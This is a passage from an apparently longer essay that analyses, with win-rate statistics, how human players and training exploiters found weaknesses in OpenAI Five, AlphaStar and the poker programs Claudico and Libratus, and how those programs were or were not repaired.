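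By the Elo formula, a 2.9 percent chance of winning corresponds to a deficit of about 610 rating points. The program had learned to estimate its chances from games against itself, so the heroes alone would give one of two equal teams roughly this advantage. Earlier that day, five volunteers from the same audience had lost to the program within 14 minutes. The audience hurt the program far more by choosing its heroes than by playing against it. Teams at the Arena couldn't choose the program's heroes, because it chose its own.

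*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) has a table of the program's major matches, which leaves out a few games against OpenAI staff and other amateurs.

| Date | Opponent | Program's wins and losses | Length of the games it lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 5, 2018 | Team of commentators and former professionals | 2–1 | 36 minutes |
| August 9, 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 | 49 and 39 minutes |
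| August 22–23, 2018 | paiN Gaming and Chinese Legends, one game each | 0–2 | 52 and 46 minutes |
| October 5, 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 | |
| January 16, 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 | |
| February 1, 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 | |
| April 13, 2019 | OG | 2–0 | |

All five losses were fairly long games. Early in its training, the program went for big group fights instead of gathering resources. It could win in under 20 minutes if the fights went well, but it couldn't recover if it fell behind. With further training, it learned to avoid fights and collect resources when it was losing. By October it could also win long games. Two of its three wins against Team Lithium took more than 48 minutes.

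OpenAI (2019) reports that the version that played OG won 99.9 percent of its games against the 2018 version, though the older one was at a disadvantage because the rules of Dota 2 had changed since it was trained. OpenAI attributes the improvement mainly to eight times as much training.

OG had won The International in 2018, but by April 2019 it was no longer clearly the best team. Irpan, a machine learning blogger, cites a ranking that placed it 11th. But the program had won twelve games in a row against four professional teams. Professionals with a 22 percent chance of winning each game would lose all twelve only about 5 percent of the time. The program was therefore very probably superhuman at the version of Dota 2 it played.

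That version allowed only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and left out items that let a player control several units at once. Seventeen heroes make 6,188 different teams of five, while the full set makes about 168 million. The program had trained with the smaller set for months, and professionals had little reason to practise with it.

The program also received data directly from the game instead of looking at a screen. It got no information about hidden parts of the map, but it received everything visible at once, while a person has to click on different parts of the map to see them. It reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, compared with about 250 for people in simple visual tests.

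The interface also had disadvantages. During the Arena, OpenAI team member nadipity opened a Reddit thread where the team answered questions. One participant pointed out that the program couldn't see the area covered by some spells, and an OpenAI researcher agreed. The program walked into harmful zones and left only after it started taking damage. OpenAI had also written fixed rules for some tasks, such as the order in which heroes bought items.

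### Forty-two wins

The Arena opened at 6 p.m. Pacific time on Thursday, April 18, and closed just before midnight on Sunday, after 78 hours. OpenAI used a copy of the program made a few days earlier and didn't change it during the event, so every team faced the same opponent.

The 42 human wins are 0.58 percent of the 7,257 games. But people abandoned 3,140 games, some of them right after choosing heroes, and Berner and colleagues count all of these as wins for the program. Without them, the human win rate is

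42/(7,257 − 3,140) = 42/4,117 ≈ 1.02 percent

The first figure slightly understates the teams' chances, because some people must have left for technical or personal reasons. The second overstates them, because most of those who left were probably losing. By the Elo formula, the two rates put the average team about 900 and 800 points behind the program. The total alone is therefore not evidence that anyone had found a weakness.

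GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* mixes the two ways of counting. It gives the program 4,075 wins, which excludes abandoned games, but a win rate of 99.4 percent, which includes them. The headline also applies the 99.4 percent to players, but it is the share of games the program won. Of the 3,193 teams, 29 (0.9 percent) won at least once.

Reports differ on how many people took part. Berner and colleagues thank 39,356 players from 225 countries. An OpenAI tweet from April 22, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), gives 30,937. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* gives 15,019 people who played against the program and 18,689 who tried the cooperative mode, in which people teamed up with copies of the program. These add up to 33,708, which would match OpenAI's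 figure if 2,771 people tried both. The highest number may include people who registered but never finished a game, though that is a guess.

This section counts only the people who played against OpenAI Five, about 15,000 in all. The exact figure of 15,019 fits the number of teams well, since 3,193 teams of five have 15,965 places and some people probably played in more than one team.

### Did the crowd improve?

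If players were learning from one another, later teams should have won more often. The first human win came in game 459, six hours and nine minutes after the Arena opened. ONE Esports, a gaming news site, identifies the winners as Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, who won in 45 minutes. Some people accused them of cheating. If humans had the same 0.58 percent chance of winning every game, the chance of no human win in the first 458 games would be about 7 percent.

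Only three teams had won by the end of the first 1,000 games, according to WIN.gg. If each had won once, the win rate was 0.3 percent in those games and 0.62 percent (39 of 6,257) in the rest. The increase may reflect learning by the players, but it could also be chance. If the 42 wins had been scattered at random over the whole event, three or fewer would have fallen in the first 1,000 games about 15 percent of the time.

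One team's ten wins also account for much of the increase. Without them, the later win rate is 0.46 percent, and chance alone would produce so few early wins about a third of the time. Even a real increase could have come from stronger teams arriving later. The numbers are compatible with some learning across the crowd but don't demonstrate it.

Most teams had little opportunity to learn, as the average team played only 2.3 games. Players spent an average of two and a half hours at the event, though one person spent nearly 30. After OG's defeat, its captain N0tail told an interviewer that OG would surely win at least one of five more games, and would be winning very reliably after fifty. Irpan cited this as an example of people's pride in adapting after very few attempts. Nobody tested the prediction with OG, and few Arena teams can have played close to fifty games.

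The winning teams played more games than the others. GamesBeat reports that teams with at least one win won 24 percent of their games. If that is their combined win rate, the 29 teams played about 175 games, or about six each. Practice may have helped them, but playing more games also raises a team's chance of winning one by luck, and a team that has just come close has more reason to keep playing.

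At least 24 of the 29 winning teams won exactly once. One team won ten times, which leaves 32 wins for the other 28 teams, so at most four of those can have won more than once. (Engadget mentions three other teams that each won three in a row, but that would bring the total to at least 44, not 42.) Most winners evidently had no method they could repeat, or stopped before they could show it.

### Ten wins in a row

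A team with a 1 percent chance of winning each game would win ten in a row about once in 10^20 attempts. Even with a 22 percent chance, about the highest consistent with the professionals' twelve losses, it would do so less than once in three million attempts. A team has to win 74 percent of its games to have even a 5 percent chance of such a streak. So this team either was much better at Dota 2 than the world champions or had found an exploit, and an exploit is far more likely.

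It used split-pushing, which means attacking buildings in one part of the map while the enemy is busy elsewhere, then leaving before a fight starts. Harsono warns in *Dota 2 Split Pushing Guide* that the tactic can bring incredible comebacks but can immediately lose the game if a team does it badly.

According to ONE Esports, the team won by concentrating on one of the three lanes and avoiding group fights. The players also killed the program's creeps before these could reach the human base. Buildings in Dota 2 take far less damage when no enemy creeps are nearby, so the program's heroes had trouble destroying anything even when they reached the base. The humans used invisibility to escape ambushes, and to attack buildings and then run away. When they had cleared a way to the program's Ancient, the program was slow to defend it, and they quickly destroyed it with items chosen for damaging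 buildings.

This plan avoided fights, which the program was best at. Dotabuff's *What can we learn from OpenAI* (2019) attributes the wins over OG mostly to correct split-second decisions in fights. The program also paid gold to bring dead heroes back immediately, so it could nearly always fight as a full team. The testers who beat DeepMind's agents at capture the flag similarly kept away from the agents' usual routes.

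In training, the program's copies probably seldom tried split-pushing against one another, just as the 2017 bot's copies had presumably never tried the trick with the creeps. The program's copies tended to attack with all five heroes instead. An OpenAI researcher wrote in nadipity's thread that the program's excellent coordination made such attacks much more dangerous than when humans tried them. The program had played about 45,000 years' worth of Dota 2 by the time a human team found this gap, which took the team a weekend.

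Parts of the weakness were already public. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* describes how human players repeatedly escaped from the program in August 2018 by becoming invisible. While the Arena was still open, a participant in nadipity's thread named split-pushing as one of the program's weaknesses. So carrying out the plan was probably harder than thinking of it. The restricted set of heroes made it harder still. In a Reddit discussion started by the writer gwern, one commenter called split-pushing the typical answer to the program's style but said the heroes best suited to it were missing.

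### Why the method didn't spread

ONE Esports, GamesBeat and Engadget do not name the players who won ten games. Without knowing how strong those players were, nobody can tell how much of their success came from the method and how much from their skill.

Other players could hear about it. ONE Esports mentions Reddit threads and Discord servers devoted to beating the program, and WIN.gg reports that teams repeated whatever had worked. But the results suggest that few teams copied it successfully. If fifty teams had learned to win one game in four, and each had played four games, they would have added about fifty wins, which is more than all the human teams at the Arena won in total.

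Time was probably one obstacle to copying the team. Ten games of 45 minutes take seven and a half hours, about a tenth of the event, and other players had to hear about the method, practise it and play it before Sunday midnight. They also needed four good teammates who were online at the same time and willing to follow the same plan. At the 2017 event, by contrast, a visitor could watch someone else lead the bot's creeps around the map and try it alone in the next game.

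Players who changed teams may have spread some knowledge of how to win. GamesBeat counts 115 players among the winners, but the 29 winning teams of five had 145 places. Unless that count leaves out some winners, several people must have won with more than one team. They may have taught their new teammates what worked, or they may just have been very good players.

### Was there an easy exploit?

Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that players had catalogued every weakness but had found none of the "easy-to-execute exploits" that bots with hand-written rules have. The winners' skill supports his claim about exploits. Their average matchmaking rating was 6,500, and 63 percent of them held the game's top rank, Immortal. OpenAI puts a rating of 5,000 at about the 95th percentile. If a simple trick had been enough to beat the program, people with much lower ratings would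 have won too.

The 2017 bot lost about fifty of roughly a thousand games against visitors, while OpenAI Five lost about three of its first thousand in the Arena.

The claim that players had found every weakness is much harder to believe, because they had only 78 hours and most teams played two or three games. The team that won ten games also answered part of OpenAI's question by beating the program reliably. Split-pushing was an exploit, though perhaps not an easy one.

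Brockman called the program's hand-written parts a clear weakness that more training wouldn't change, but thought the program could still learn to deal with invisibility. He also said the result gave OpenAI more confidence that it could make future AI systems robust and hard to subvert. The Arena offers limited support for that. A low average success rate is reassuring if attackers act separately and soon give up, but less so if they have months to teach one another a method that works.

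Before the Arena opened, gwern suggested that if players around the world coordinated their attempts and still could not drag the program into long games or beat it with a trick, it would be safe to conclude that the program was really good. The program passed this test against nearly everyone but failed it against one team.

In a bolder forecast, Irpan fully expected somebody to find a "cheese" strategy, gaming slang for an unsporting trick, because visitors had found many against the 2017 bot. He also thought the number of teams would matter more than their skill, and joked that a million teams rated 3,000 would have to win eventually. Somebody did find a strategy, but skill mattered more than he expected. The winners were rated far above 3,000, and the thousands of other teams made little difference to the result.

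Playing many games still helped show that the program could lose. Irpan mentioned that OpenAI Five might simply be too good, like the version of AlphaGo that won 60 games against professionals. At the Arena's average rate of human wins, a 60-game series would have had a 71 percent chance of ending without one, in which case observers would have learned nothing about split-pushing.

OpenAI closed the Arena on schedule and retired the program from competition, partly because every update to Dota 2 would have required more training. We therefore don't know whether more teams would have learned to beat it with another week of practice. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, proposed a 2026 match in League of Legends, a similar game, but it apparently hasn't taken place. Games of Legends' *T1 stats in Worlds 2026 Main Event* lists only ordinary tournaments that year for the Korean team T1.

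### What Rerun found

Another program soon did far better against OpenAI Five than the crowd had. Between May and July 2019, OpenAI trained a program called Rerun from scratch, using the final settings from the first project. Rerun needed about a fifth as much computing power to train as OpenAI Five, and it won more than 98 percent of its games against OpenAI Five's final version, which was practically the same as the Arena version. By the Elo formula, that win rate means a lead of at least 676 points.

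The Arena version was therefore very exploitable in the strict sense. A best response would beat it at least as often as Rerun did, whereas perfect play would win about half of its games against itself. The public's 1 percent win rate measures how hard it was for people to find and use a winning strategy in a few days, and is little evidence of how many such strategies existed.

Rerun and the human team that won ten games in a row probably beat OpenAI Five in different ways. Rerun also learned by self-play and most likely won by playing the way OpenAI Five did, but better. The human team won by avoiding fights and split-pushing. Rerun's wins over OpenAI Five therefore don't show that it had learned to deal with split-pushing, and the same team might have beaten Rerun too, even though Rerun was much stronger than OpenAI Five.

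## AlphaStar on the StarCraft II ladder: what changes when players do not know their opponent

The team that beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row knew what it was playing and could prepare. But when DeepMind tested AlphaStar, its program for the war game StarCraft II, on the public ladder in the summer of 2019, it used anonymous accounts, and most opponents didn't know they were facing a program. The final version won 61 of 90 games and reached a rating above 99.8 percent of ranked players. The test doesn't show that AlphaStar could beat the best professionals, and hardly anyone had a chance to look for an exploit.

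StarCraft II is usually played by two players against each other. Each chooses one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and buildings. Workers gather resources, which pay for more workers, buildings and an army. According to The Escapist's *Human Ingenuity Beats AI’s Machine Precision*, a worker costs 50 and brings in 40 a minute, so a player who keeps adding workers soon grows rich but can't stop even a small army. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units, so they have to scout to learn what the opponent is building. Games run in real time and last about ten minutes, and a player with no buildings left loses.

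### Ten wins in private

In December 2018 AlphaStar played five games each against two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, and won all ten. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) announced the results a month later and ranked MaNa among the ten strongest Protoss players. TLO normally plays Zerg, but he had to play Protoss because AlphaStar could then play only Protoss against Protoss, on a single map.

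AlphaStar had the physical advantage of receiving data on everything near its units at once, while people have to move a camera around the map. It could also act extremely fast in battle without ever misclicking. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) found that in every win over MaNa, AlphaStar had a five-second burst of roughly 500 actions per minute or more in combat. In fifteen games between professionals, combat peaks were mostly between 200 and 350, and no player clearly exceeded 450. With a difference that large, speed probably mattered a good deal, although DeepMind credits the wins to better decisions.

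The professionals also had little chance to learn from their losses, because DeepMind used a different version of AlphaStar for every game. Each version tended to build different units, so a weakness that TLO noticed in one game might be absent from the next.

### MaNa's transport ship

On January 24, 2019, MaNa played one more game, live, against another version of AlphaStar. This version had to move a camera as people do, and DeepMind had trained it for only seven days.

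AlphaStar got ahead again. It built a large army, mostly of mobile units called Stalkers, and marched towards MaNa's base. MaNa loaded two slow but powerful units called Immortals into a flying transport and dropped them inside AlphaStar's base. They could not have done decisive damage on their own, but AlphaStar turned its whole army around to deal with them. When the army arrived, MaNa picked them up and flew away. The same thing happened when AlphaStar set out again. Meanwhile, MaNa kept building. According to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a report on the gaming site Team Liquid, he finally beat the Stalkers with an overpowering army of Immortals.

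Most good players would have left a few units at home after the second drop, or ignored the drops and attacked MaNa's base. One reader commented below *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* that the problem was AlphaStar's perfectly consistent response. After two or three drops, MaNa could count on AlphaStar to respond the same way. He found, tested and used the weakness within one game, so he didn't need other people to test it for him.

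MaNa's single win doesn't prove the same plan would have worked in the next game, or against the versions that had beaten him in December. Korzekwa considers three explanations for AlphaStar's loss: the camera made the game harder for it, seven days of training were too few, or it had exploitable weaknesses all along and MaNa needed several games to find one. Korzekwa favours the first two. The versions that played TLO had about as much training as the version that lost to MaNa, and they lost 94 percent of their training games against the versions that later beat him.

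But on DeepMind's internal ranking, the version with the camera was almost as strong as a new version without it. If that ranking is accurate, neither the camera nor the short training explains much. The ranking came from games against other versions of AlphaStar, though, and few of those may have tried repeated drops, so it may not reflect this weakness at all.

### A blind trial

In July 2019 Blizzard, the maker of StarCraft II, invited players on its European server to take part in a test of AlphaStar. Blizzard's *DeepMind Research on Ladder* explains the rules. Players could opt in through a window in the game, and most did. The ordinary matchmaking system might then pair them with AlphaStar, but Blizzard would not reveal when or how often. Wins and losses changed a player's rating as usual, so anyone who tried a silly plan risked lowering their rating.

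DeepMind tested AlphaStar on the ladder to see how well it did against opponents using their usual mix of strategies. People who know they are playing a program may instead look for weaknesses to exploit, as visitors did with OpenAI's one-against-one bot. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) state in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that the test did not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar was under repeated play.

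The new AlphaStar could play all three races, with a separate neural network for each. It received detailed information only through a camera view and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. DeepMind set the action limit with help from TLO, who had joined the project. Korzekwa looked at games that players believed were against AlphaStar and found peaks of no more than 380 actions per minute, outside combat.

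DeepMind tested each race at three stages of training. The first version had only learned to imitate people and played 30 games per race. The second had trained for 27 days against other versions and played 60 per race. The final version had trained for 44 days and played 30 per race, for a total of 360 games across the three races. None of the versions learned from its ladder games, but players had no way of knowing which one they had met.

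### What the ratings mean

Blizzard's ratings work like Elo ratings on a different scale. Vinyals and colleagues give the chance of winning as approximately

P = Φ(*d*/568)

where *d* is the player's rating lead and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. A lead of 400 points therefore means winning about 76 percent of games, compared with an expected score of 91 percent in chess.

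The table shows the final version's results. The last column applies the formula to TLO, whose rating the same method puts at 6,334.

| AlphaStar's race | Wins in 30 games | Rating | Ranked players below it | Estimated chance of beating TLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 | 6,275 | 99.93% | 46% |
| Terran | 18 | 6,048 | 99.86% | 31% |
| Zerg | 18 | 5,835 | 99.76% | 19% |

With 30 games, each rating has a standard error of about 130 to 150 points, so the chances in the last column could easily be off by up to ten percentage points. Even so, AlphaStar would probably not have been the favourite with any of the three races against TLO, who was not the best player in the world.

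AlphaStar was rated "above 99.8 percent" of ranked players, but it still lost 29 of its last 90 games because the ladder paired it with people near its own level. The comparison covers about 90,000 people on the European server who had played enough in recent months to receive a rank, many of them casual players. By the percentages in the table, about 60 of these 90,000 people were rated above AlphaStar's Protoss, 130 above its Terran and 220 above its Zerg.

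Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, estimated that 50 to 100 people worldwide could still beat AlphaStar (Kahn, 2019, *Artificial Intelligence Can Now Beat Nearly Everyone at Video Game Starcraft 2*). Presumably he meant people who would usually beat it, since others did so occasionally. In Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Mastered Backgammon, Chess and Go. Now It Takes On StarCraft II*, David Churchill, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper before publication, compares the result to beating NBA substitutes rather than LeBron James. The ladder results don't support some observers' description of AlphaStar as essentially superhuman.

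### How players found the accounts

AlphaStar's identity stayed secret for about 50 games per race. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that some players then noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. Recordings of those games showed the accounts' owner doing things that were extremely hard or impossible for a person.

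The suspected accounts also never assigned groups of units to keys, which good players do so that they can select them quickly. Lowko, a Dutch player who streams his games, became suspicious near the end of one game because his opponent, though hopelessly behind, was flying workers into Lowko's base to fight. After winning, he watched the recording and found odd behaviour throughout.

DeepMind stopped the test of the second version while its rating was still rising. For the final version, it switched regularly between several accounts that started at different ratings, so that no account's history would identify the program. As a result, DeepMind could no longer read the program's rating off the ladder and had to calculate it from the game results.

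The discovery probably did little to help AlphaStar's opponents. Korzekwa found no clear case of a player who recognized the program during a game, and someone who recognized it afterwards couldn't ask for a rematch. To exploit a known weakness, a player would have had to meet AlphaStar again by chance, before DeepMind replaced that version, and recognize it in time. At most 90 people played against the final version.

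### Weaknesses in the recordings

Players posted dozens of recordings of games against suspected AlphaStar accounts, and Korzekwa found several mistakes in them that skilled people almost never make. The program trapped its own units inside its base with its buildings, and it stuck with a strategy that was clearly failing. It also crowded its army into a dangerous bottleneck to reach one cleverly placed enemy unit. This resembles the mistake MaNa exploited, since in both cases a small, well-placed threat drew in a whole army.

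This evidence is limited because people are more likely to post games they won, and Korzekwa didn't count how often each mistake decided the result. The recordings also date from before mid-September, so many may show earlier versions of AlphaStar.

TLO, who had seen many of AlphaStar's games, told Rock Paper Shotgun (*I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*) that AlphaStar sometimes blew up its own units with weapons that damage everything in an area. He also said it didn't always notice everything when he attacked in several places at once, because it had to use a camera. MaNa could still see weaknesses too, but did not say what they were.

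The remaining evidence is anecdotal. Forum users complained that AlphaStar dealt badly with armies of flying units and with the late stages of long games. One user watched it fall for the same traps repeatedly in a single game and concluded that a professional who knew his opponent would never lose, but one game is weak evidence for that.

### Exploiters in training

Before the ladder test, DeepMind trained AlphaStar in a league against other programs, including agents that were there to expose the main agents' weaknesses. DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* article (2019) compares these agents to friends who help a player improve by attacking his flaws instead of trying to beat everybody.

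All the agents began by imitating people in 971,000 recorded games. Imitation alone produced a program that ranked above 84 percent of players. DeepMind then trained twelve agents for 44 days. Each race had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. The system periodically added frozen copies of the agents to the league as permanent opponents, and had made almost 900 by the end.

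A main exploiter plays against the current main agents and learns strategies that beat them. If it wins less than 20 percent of the time, it can practise against earlier copies of them instead, mostly ones it beats about half the time. This lets it learn from some wins, which the attacking program in Timbers and colleagues' chess experiment lacked. When it beats all three main agents in more than 70 percent of games, or runs out of time, the league keeps a frozen copy. The exploiter then starts again from the imitation of human play, since without this reset it might spend the whole 44 days refining one strategy.

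League exploiters are trained to find a strategy that beats every player in the league, including old copies. They don't have to defend against main exploiters, so they can develop strategies that are powerful but easy to counter.

The main agents have to learn those counters. They play about half of their games against frozen copies from the league, each chosen with probability proportional to (1 − *x*)^*p*, where *x* is the main agent's chance of winning and *p* sets how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. If *p* is 2, an opponent that the main agent beats half the time is chosen 25 times as often as one that it beats 90 percent of the time. If opponents were chosen at random, an agent could ignore a single strategy that beats it among hundreds that do not.

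TLO showed Rock Paper Shotgun a possible result of this training. StarCraft players often wall off the entrance to their base, leaving a small gap for their own units, and AlphaStar had placed one unit in the gap. Vinyals credited the training in general and the exploiters especially, because an exploiter would probably have sent units through the gap if it had been open.

Vinyals and colleagues measured the exploiters' effect in a smaller experiment with one map and only Protoss. They rated the main agents against a separate set of test agents. They also compared whole leagues, using the mixture of agents from each league that is hardest to exploit. In the league comparison, a higher percentage means a league does better against the other.

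| Agents in the league | Rating of the main agents | Performance of the whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| Main agents and main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| Main agents and both kinds of exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

By the paper's formula, the 284-point gap between the first and last rows means the higher-rated side wins about two games in three. The effect on whole leagues looks much larger, which would make sense if the exploiters mainly remove weaknesses and raise average strength less.

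Another comparison in the paper shows that a rating can hide a weakness. An agent that trained only against its current self had a rating of 1,519, close to the 1,540 of an agent that also played past versions of itself. But the first agent had lost some of its ability to beat certain past versions. It won only 46 percent of its games against its most difficult past version, while the second won 71 percent against its own.

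During the full training run, the main exploiters did worse over time, and the main agents beat more of the human strategies that the researchers had kept out of training. Both results suggest that AlphaStar became harder to exploit, at least for other programs, but they don't show how it would do against people who knew what they were playing. The exploiters all started from the same model trained to imitate human games, and a penalty discouraged every agent from straying far from it, so they would have had difficulty finding a strange plan that no recorded player had used.

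### What a coordinated crowd would have had

The ladder results show how AlphaStar did against good players who had prepared for ordinary human opponents. They aren't evidence that AlphaStar would have held up against a crowd like the one at OpenAI's open, announced event, because players there could choose to play the same program again and tell others what worked.

A crowd that included top players could have won some games without an exploit, since AlphaStar's opponents on the ladder already won about a third of the time. An exploit would have had to raise that win rate, and distinguishing the increase from luck would have taken more games than against a program that almost never loses. A player who normally wins 32 percent of games against AlphaStar has about a 1 percent chance of winning at least 12 out of 20 by luck. At ten minutes a game, 20 games take less than three and a half hours.

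A successful method might also have spread more easily than the split-pushing that beat OpenAI Five, because a StarCraft player doesn't have to find four teammates who will follow the same plan. Dropping units from a transport is a common tactic, so if the final version still had the weakness that MaNa exploited, many good players could have exploited it as soon as they heard about it. But further training might have removed it. TLO's remark about attacks in several places would then have been an obvious idea to test.

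DeepMind published recordings of every ladder game, which would have helped a crowd prepare, but it released them only after the test was over.

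## Poker: a program repaired overnight, and why collusion was barred

In January 2017, four poker professionals, Dong Kim, Jason Les, Jimmy Chou and Daniel McAulay, played 120,000 hands against Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University. Unlike AlphaStar's opponents on the ladder, they knew they were playing a program, faced it every day for 20 days, and compared notes each evening. They still lost 1,766,250 chips. Libratus repaired its own strategy overnight while they studied.

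The game was two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and the dealer turns up five shared cards in three stages. There are four betting rounds, one before the first stage and one after each stage. A player can fold (give up the hand), match the opponent's bet, or raise by any amount up to all their chips. If nobody folds, the best five-card hand wins. Before each hand, one player must put in 50 chips and the other 100, and the players swap these amounts every hand. The larger bet is called the big blind, and researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind, or mbb. Someone who folded every hand would lose an average of 75 chips, or 750 mbb, per hand.

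### Odd bets against Claudico

Kim and Les had already beaten an earlier Carnegie Mellon program, Claudico, in 2015. Together with Doug Polk and Bjorn Li, they won 732,713 chips in 80,000 hands, or 92 mbb per hand. To reduce the role of luck, the organizers dealt every hand twice with the cards reversed. If Polk had a pair of aces against Claudico's kings, Les, in another room, had the kings against Claudico's aces. Even so, the professionals may just have been lucky, though they were probably better than Claudico. Ganzfried (2015), one of Claudico's creators, reports in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* that the result was statistically significant at the 90 percent level but not at 95.

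Claudico had worked out its strategy in advance for a limited number of bet sizes, and it treated every other bet as one of those. Let *x* be the opponent's bet and A and B the nearest sizes that Claudico knew, all as fractions of the pot (the chips already at stake). It read the bet as A with probability

(B − *x*)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + *x*))

and otherwise as B. Suppose the opponent bet 100 into a pot of 500, and the nearest known sizes were no bet at all and a quarter of the pot. Then *x* is 0.2, A is 0, B is 0.25, and the formula gives one sixth. One time in six, Claudico would play on as if nobody had bet, with a wrong idea of the pot.

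Such errors could grow during a hand. Claudico once folded an ace and a four after putting in close to 10,000 of its 20,000 chips, because it calculated as if it had put in only about 7,000. Continuing would have been profitable with a 25 percent chance of winning, and Claudico had about 33 percent. Spectators also looked for such mistakes, and picked out several hands it had played badly in a thread of about 1,600 posts on the poker forum Two Plus Two.

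Les told Brian Pempus of the magazine Card Player that once the team had learned which weird bets Claudico handled badly, it made them often. Claudico didn't adjust to the players, so they could repeat whatever worked. They also caught it bluffing. With three spades on the table, a player who holds the ace of spades knows that his opponent can't have the best possible flush (five cards of one suit). Claudico didn't properly account for this, so it sometimes bet all its chips as if it had the best flush when Les could see from his own cards that it didn't.

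Partway through the match, Claudico's developers removed its very large bets because it was bluffing with the wrong hands. Kim later told Ganzfried that, by the players' analysis, Claudico had been making money on those bets. Removing them may therefore have helped the players.

### How Libratus defended itself

Libratus had three layers of defence, according to its creators, Brown and Sandholm (2017). The first was a strategy called the blueprint, computed before the match. No-limit hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, far too many to work through, so Brown and Sandholm simplified the game by keeping only some bet sizes and treating similar hands as identical. This reduced the number of decision points to about 10^12, according to *Libratus*, their short description of the program.

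The program then played this simplified game against itself. After each simulated hand, it calculated how much more or less each alternative action would have earned, and added the difference to that action's running total, called its regret. It chose actions with high regret more often in later hands. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of all the strategies used approaches perfect play of the simplified game.

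Libratus's second layer took over from the blueprint by the third betting round at the latest, calculating a more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand during play. It recalculated whenever the opponent made a bet it hadn't considered, using the exact amount, so it no longer had to round the opponent's bets.

Recalculating part of a poker strategy is risky because the new plan might do better against most of the hands an opponent could hold but worse against a few. The opponent could then steer the game into that part whenever he held one of those few. To guard against this, Libratus included a hypothetical choice in its calculations. With each possible hand, the opponent could either accept the hand's expected earnings under the blueprint or play on against the new plan. The program searched for a plan under which playing on would earn him no more than accepting.

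This works only if the blueprint's estimates are reasonably accurate. If they are off by at most Δ, the result is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best strategy that differs from the blueprint only in the recalculated parts. Libratus was not fully protected in practice, because it used a method without this guarantee when it first reached the third round. In a small version of poker, where Brown and Sandholm could measure exploitability exactly, a program that rounded unfamiliar bets could lose up to 1,465 mbb per hand. Recalculating with the safeguard reduced that maximum to 119.

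The first two betting rounds still relied mostly on the blueprint, so Libratus had to round some bets there to the nearest size in the blueprint. To deal with this, the third layer chose three first-round bet sizes each evening, based on how often the four professionals had used them and how far they were from the nearest blueprint size. A supercomputer worked out responses to them overnight, and in the morning Libratus added those that were accurate enough.

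This kind of repair works against every opponent because it moves the strategy closer to perfect play instead of countering one person's habits. By contrast, attackers found ways around the repairs to the Go program KataGo.

### Every shared discovery was also a clue

The professionals spent hours each night reviewing the day's hands. Chou said that they had high hopes in the first couple of days, but that every weakness they found was gone the next day (Spice and Allen, 2017, *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player*). Kim told Aupperlee they were "literally one step behind Libratus every day" (*How a pokerbot beat four of the best players in the world*). According to Sandholm, large weaknesses sometimes took more than one night to repair.

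The repairs closed only one kind of gap, unfamiliar bet sizes early in the hand, but the professionals increasingly concentrated on that part of the game. Sandholm says in Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* that they began to bet more aggressively early on, no doubt to avoid the last rounds, where Libratus's second layer calculated afresh. This shifted their play into the area that the third layer was repairing.

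Sharing discoveries may have hurt the players. Libratus ranked bet sizes by how often the four players used them in total. If one professional had kept an odd bet to himself, it might have stayed out of the top three for several nights. Once all four used it, Libratus was more likely to repair it at once. Players lose nothing by telling teammates about a weakness in a fixed program, but against Libratus they might have done better to save their discoveries for the last day, after the final repair. That would have left them only a twentieth of the match in which to use them.

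Kim also admitted that some of the weaknesses had never existed. Luck makes it hard to tell real weaknesses from imagined ones in poker. Libratus won by 147 mbb per hand, with a p-value of 0.0002 if one treats the hands as independent. That implies a standard error of roughly 40 mbb per hand for the whole match and about 180 mbb for one day's 6,000 hands. Even a new tactic that all four players used all day would have had to gain about 360 mbb per hand to stand out clearly from luck. The players could learn more by examining individual hands for mistakes, as they presumably did each night.

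At first glance, the changing score seems to show that the repairs worked. The professionals recovered from an early deficit of 193,000 chips with big wins on days four and six, according to the South China Morning Post's *The world's best poker bot is learning, now crushing humanity again*. After about 28,000 hands they were only 50,500 behind, according to Card Player's *Poker Pros Climbing Out Of The Hole In Heads-Up Battle Against Machine*. By the end of the ninth day, they were 459,154 behind.

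| Part of the match | Hands | Chips won by Libratus | Average per hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until the professionals' recovery | About 28,000 | 50,500 | 18 mbb |
| From then to the end of day nine | About 21,000 | 409,000 | 192 mbb |
| Days ten to twenty | About 71,000 | 1,307,000 | 185 mbb |
| Whole match | 120,000 | 1,766,250 | 147 mbb |

However, the jump from 18 mbb to an average of 186 in the rest of the match is less than two standard errors. Measuring from a point where the humans had done unusually well also exaggerates it. The repairs may have caused some of the change, but so may luck, tiredness or the professionals' own experiments. Brown and Sandholm did not play a second match without the repairs, so nobody knows how much of the final margin came from the repairs.

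### Why more advisers would have had little to find

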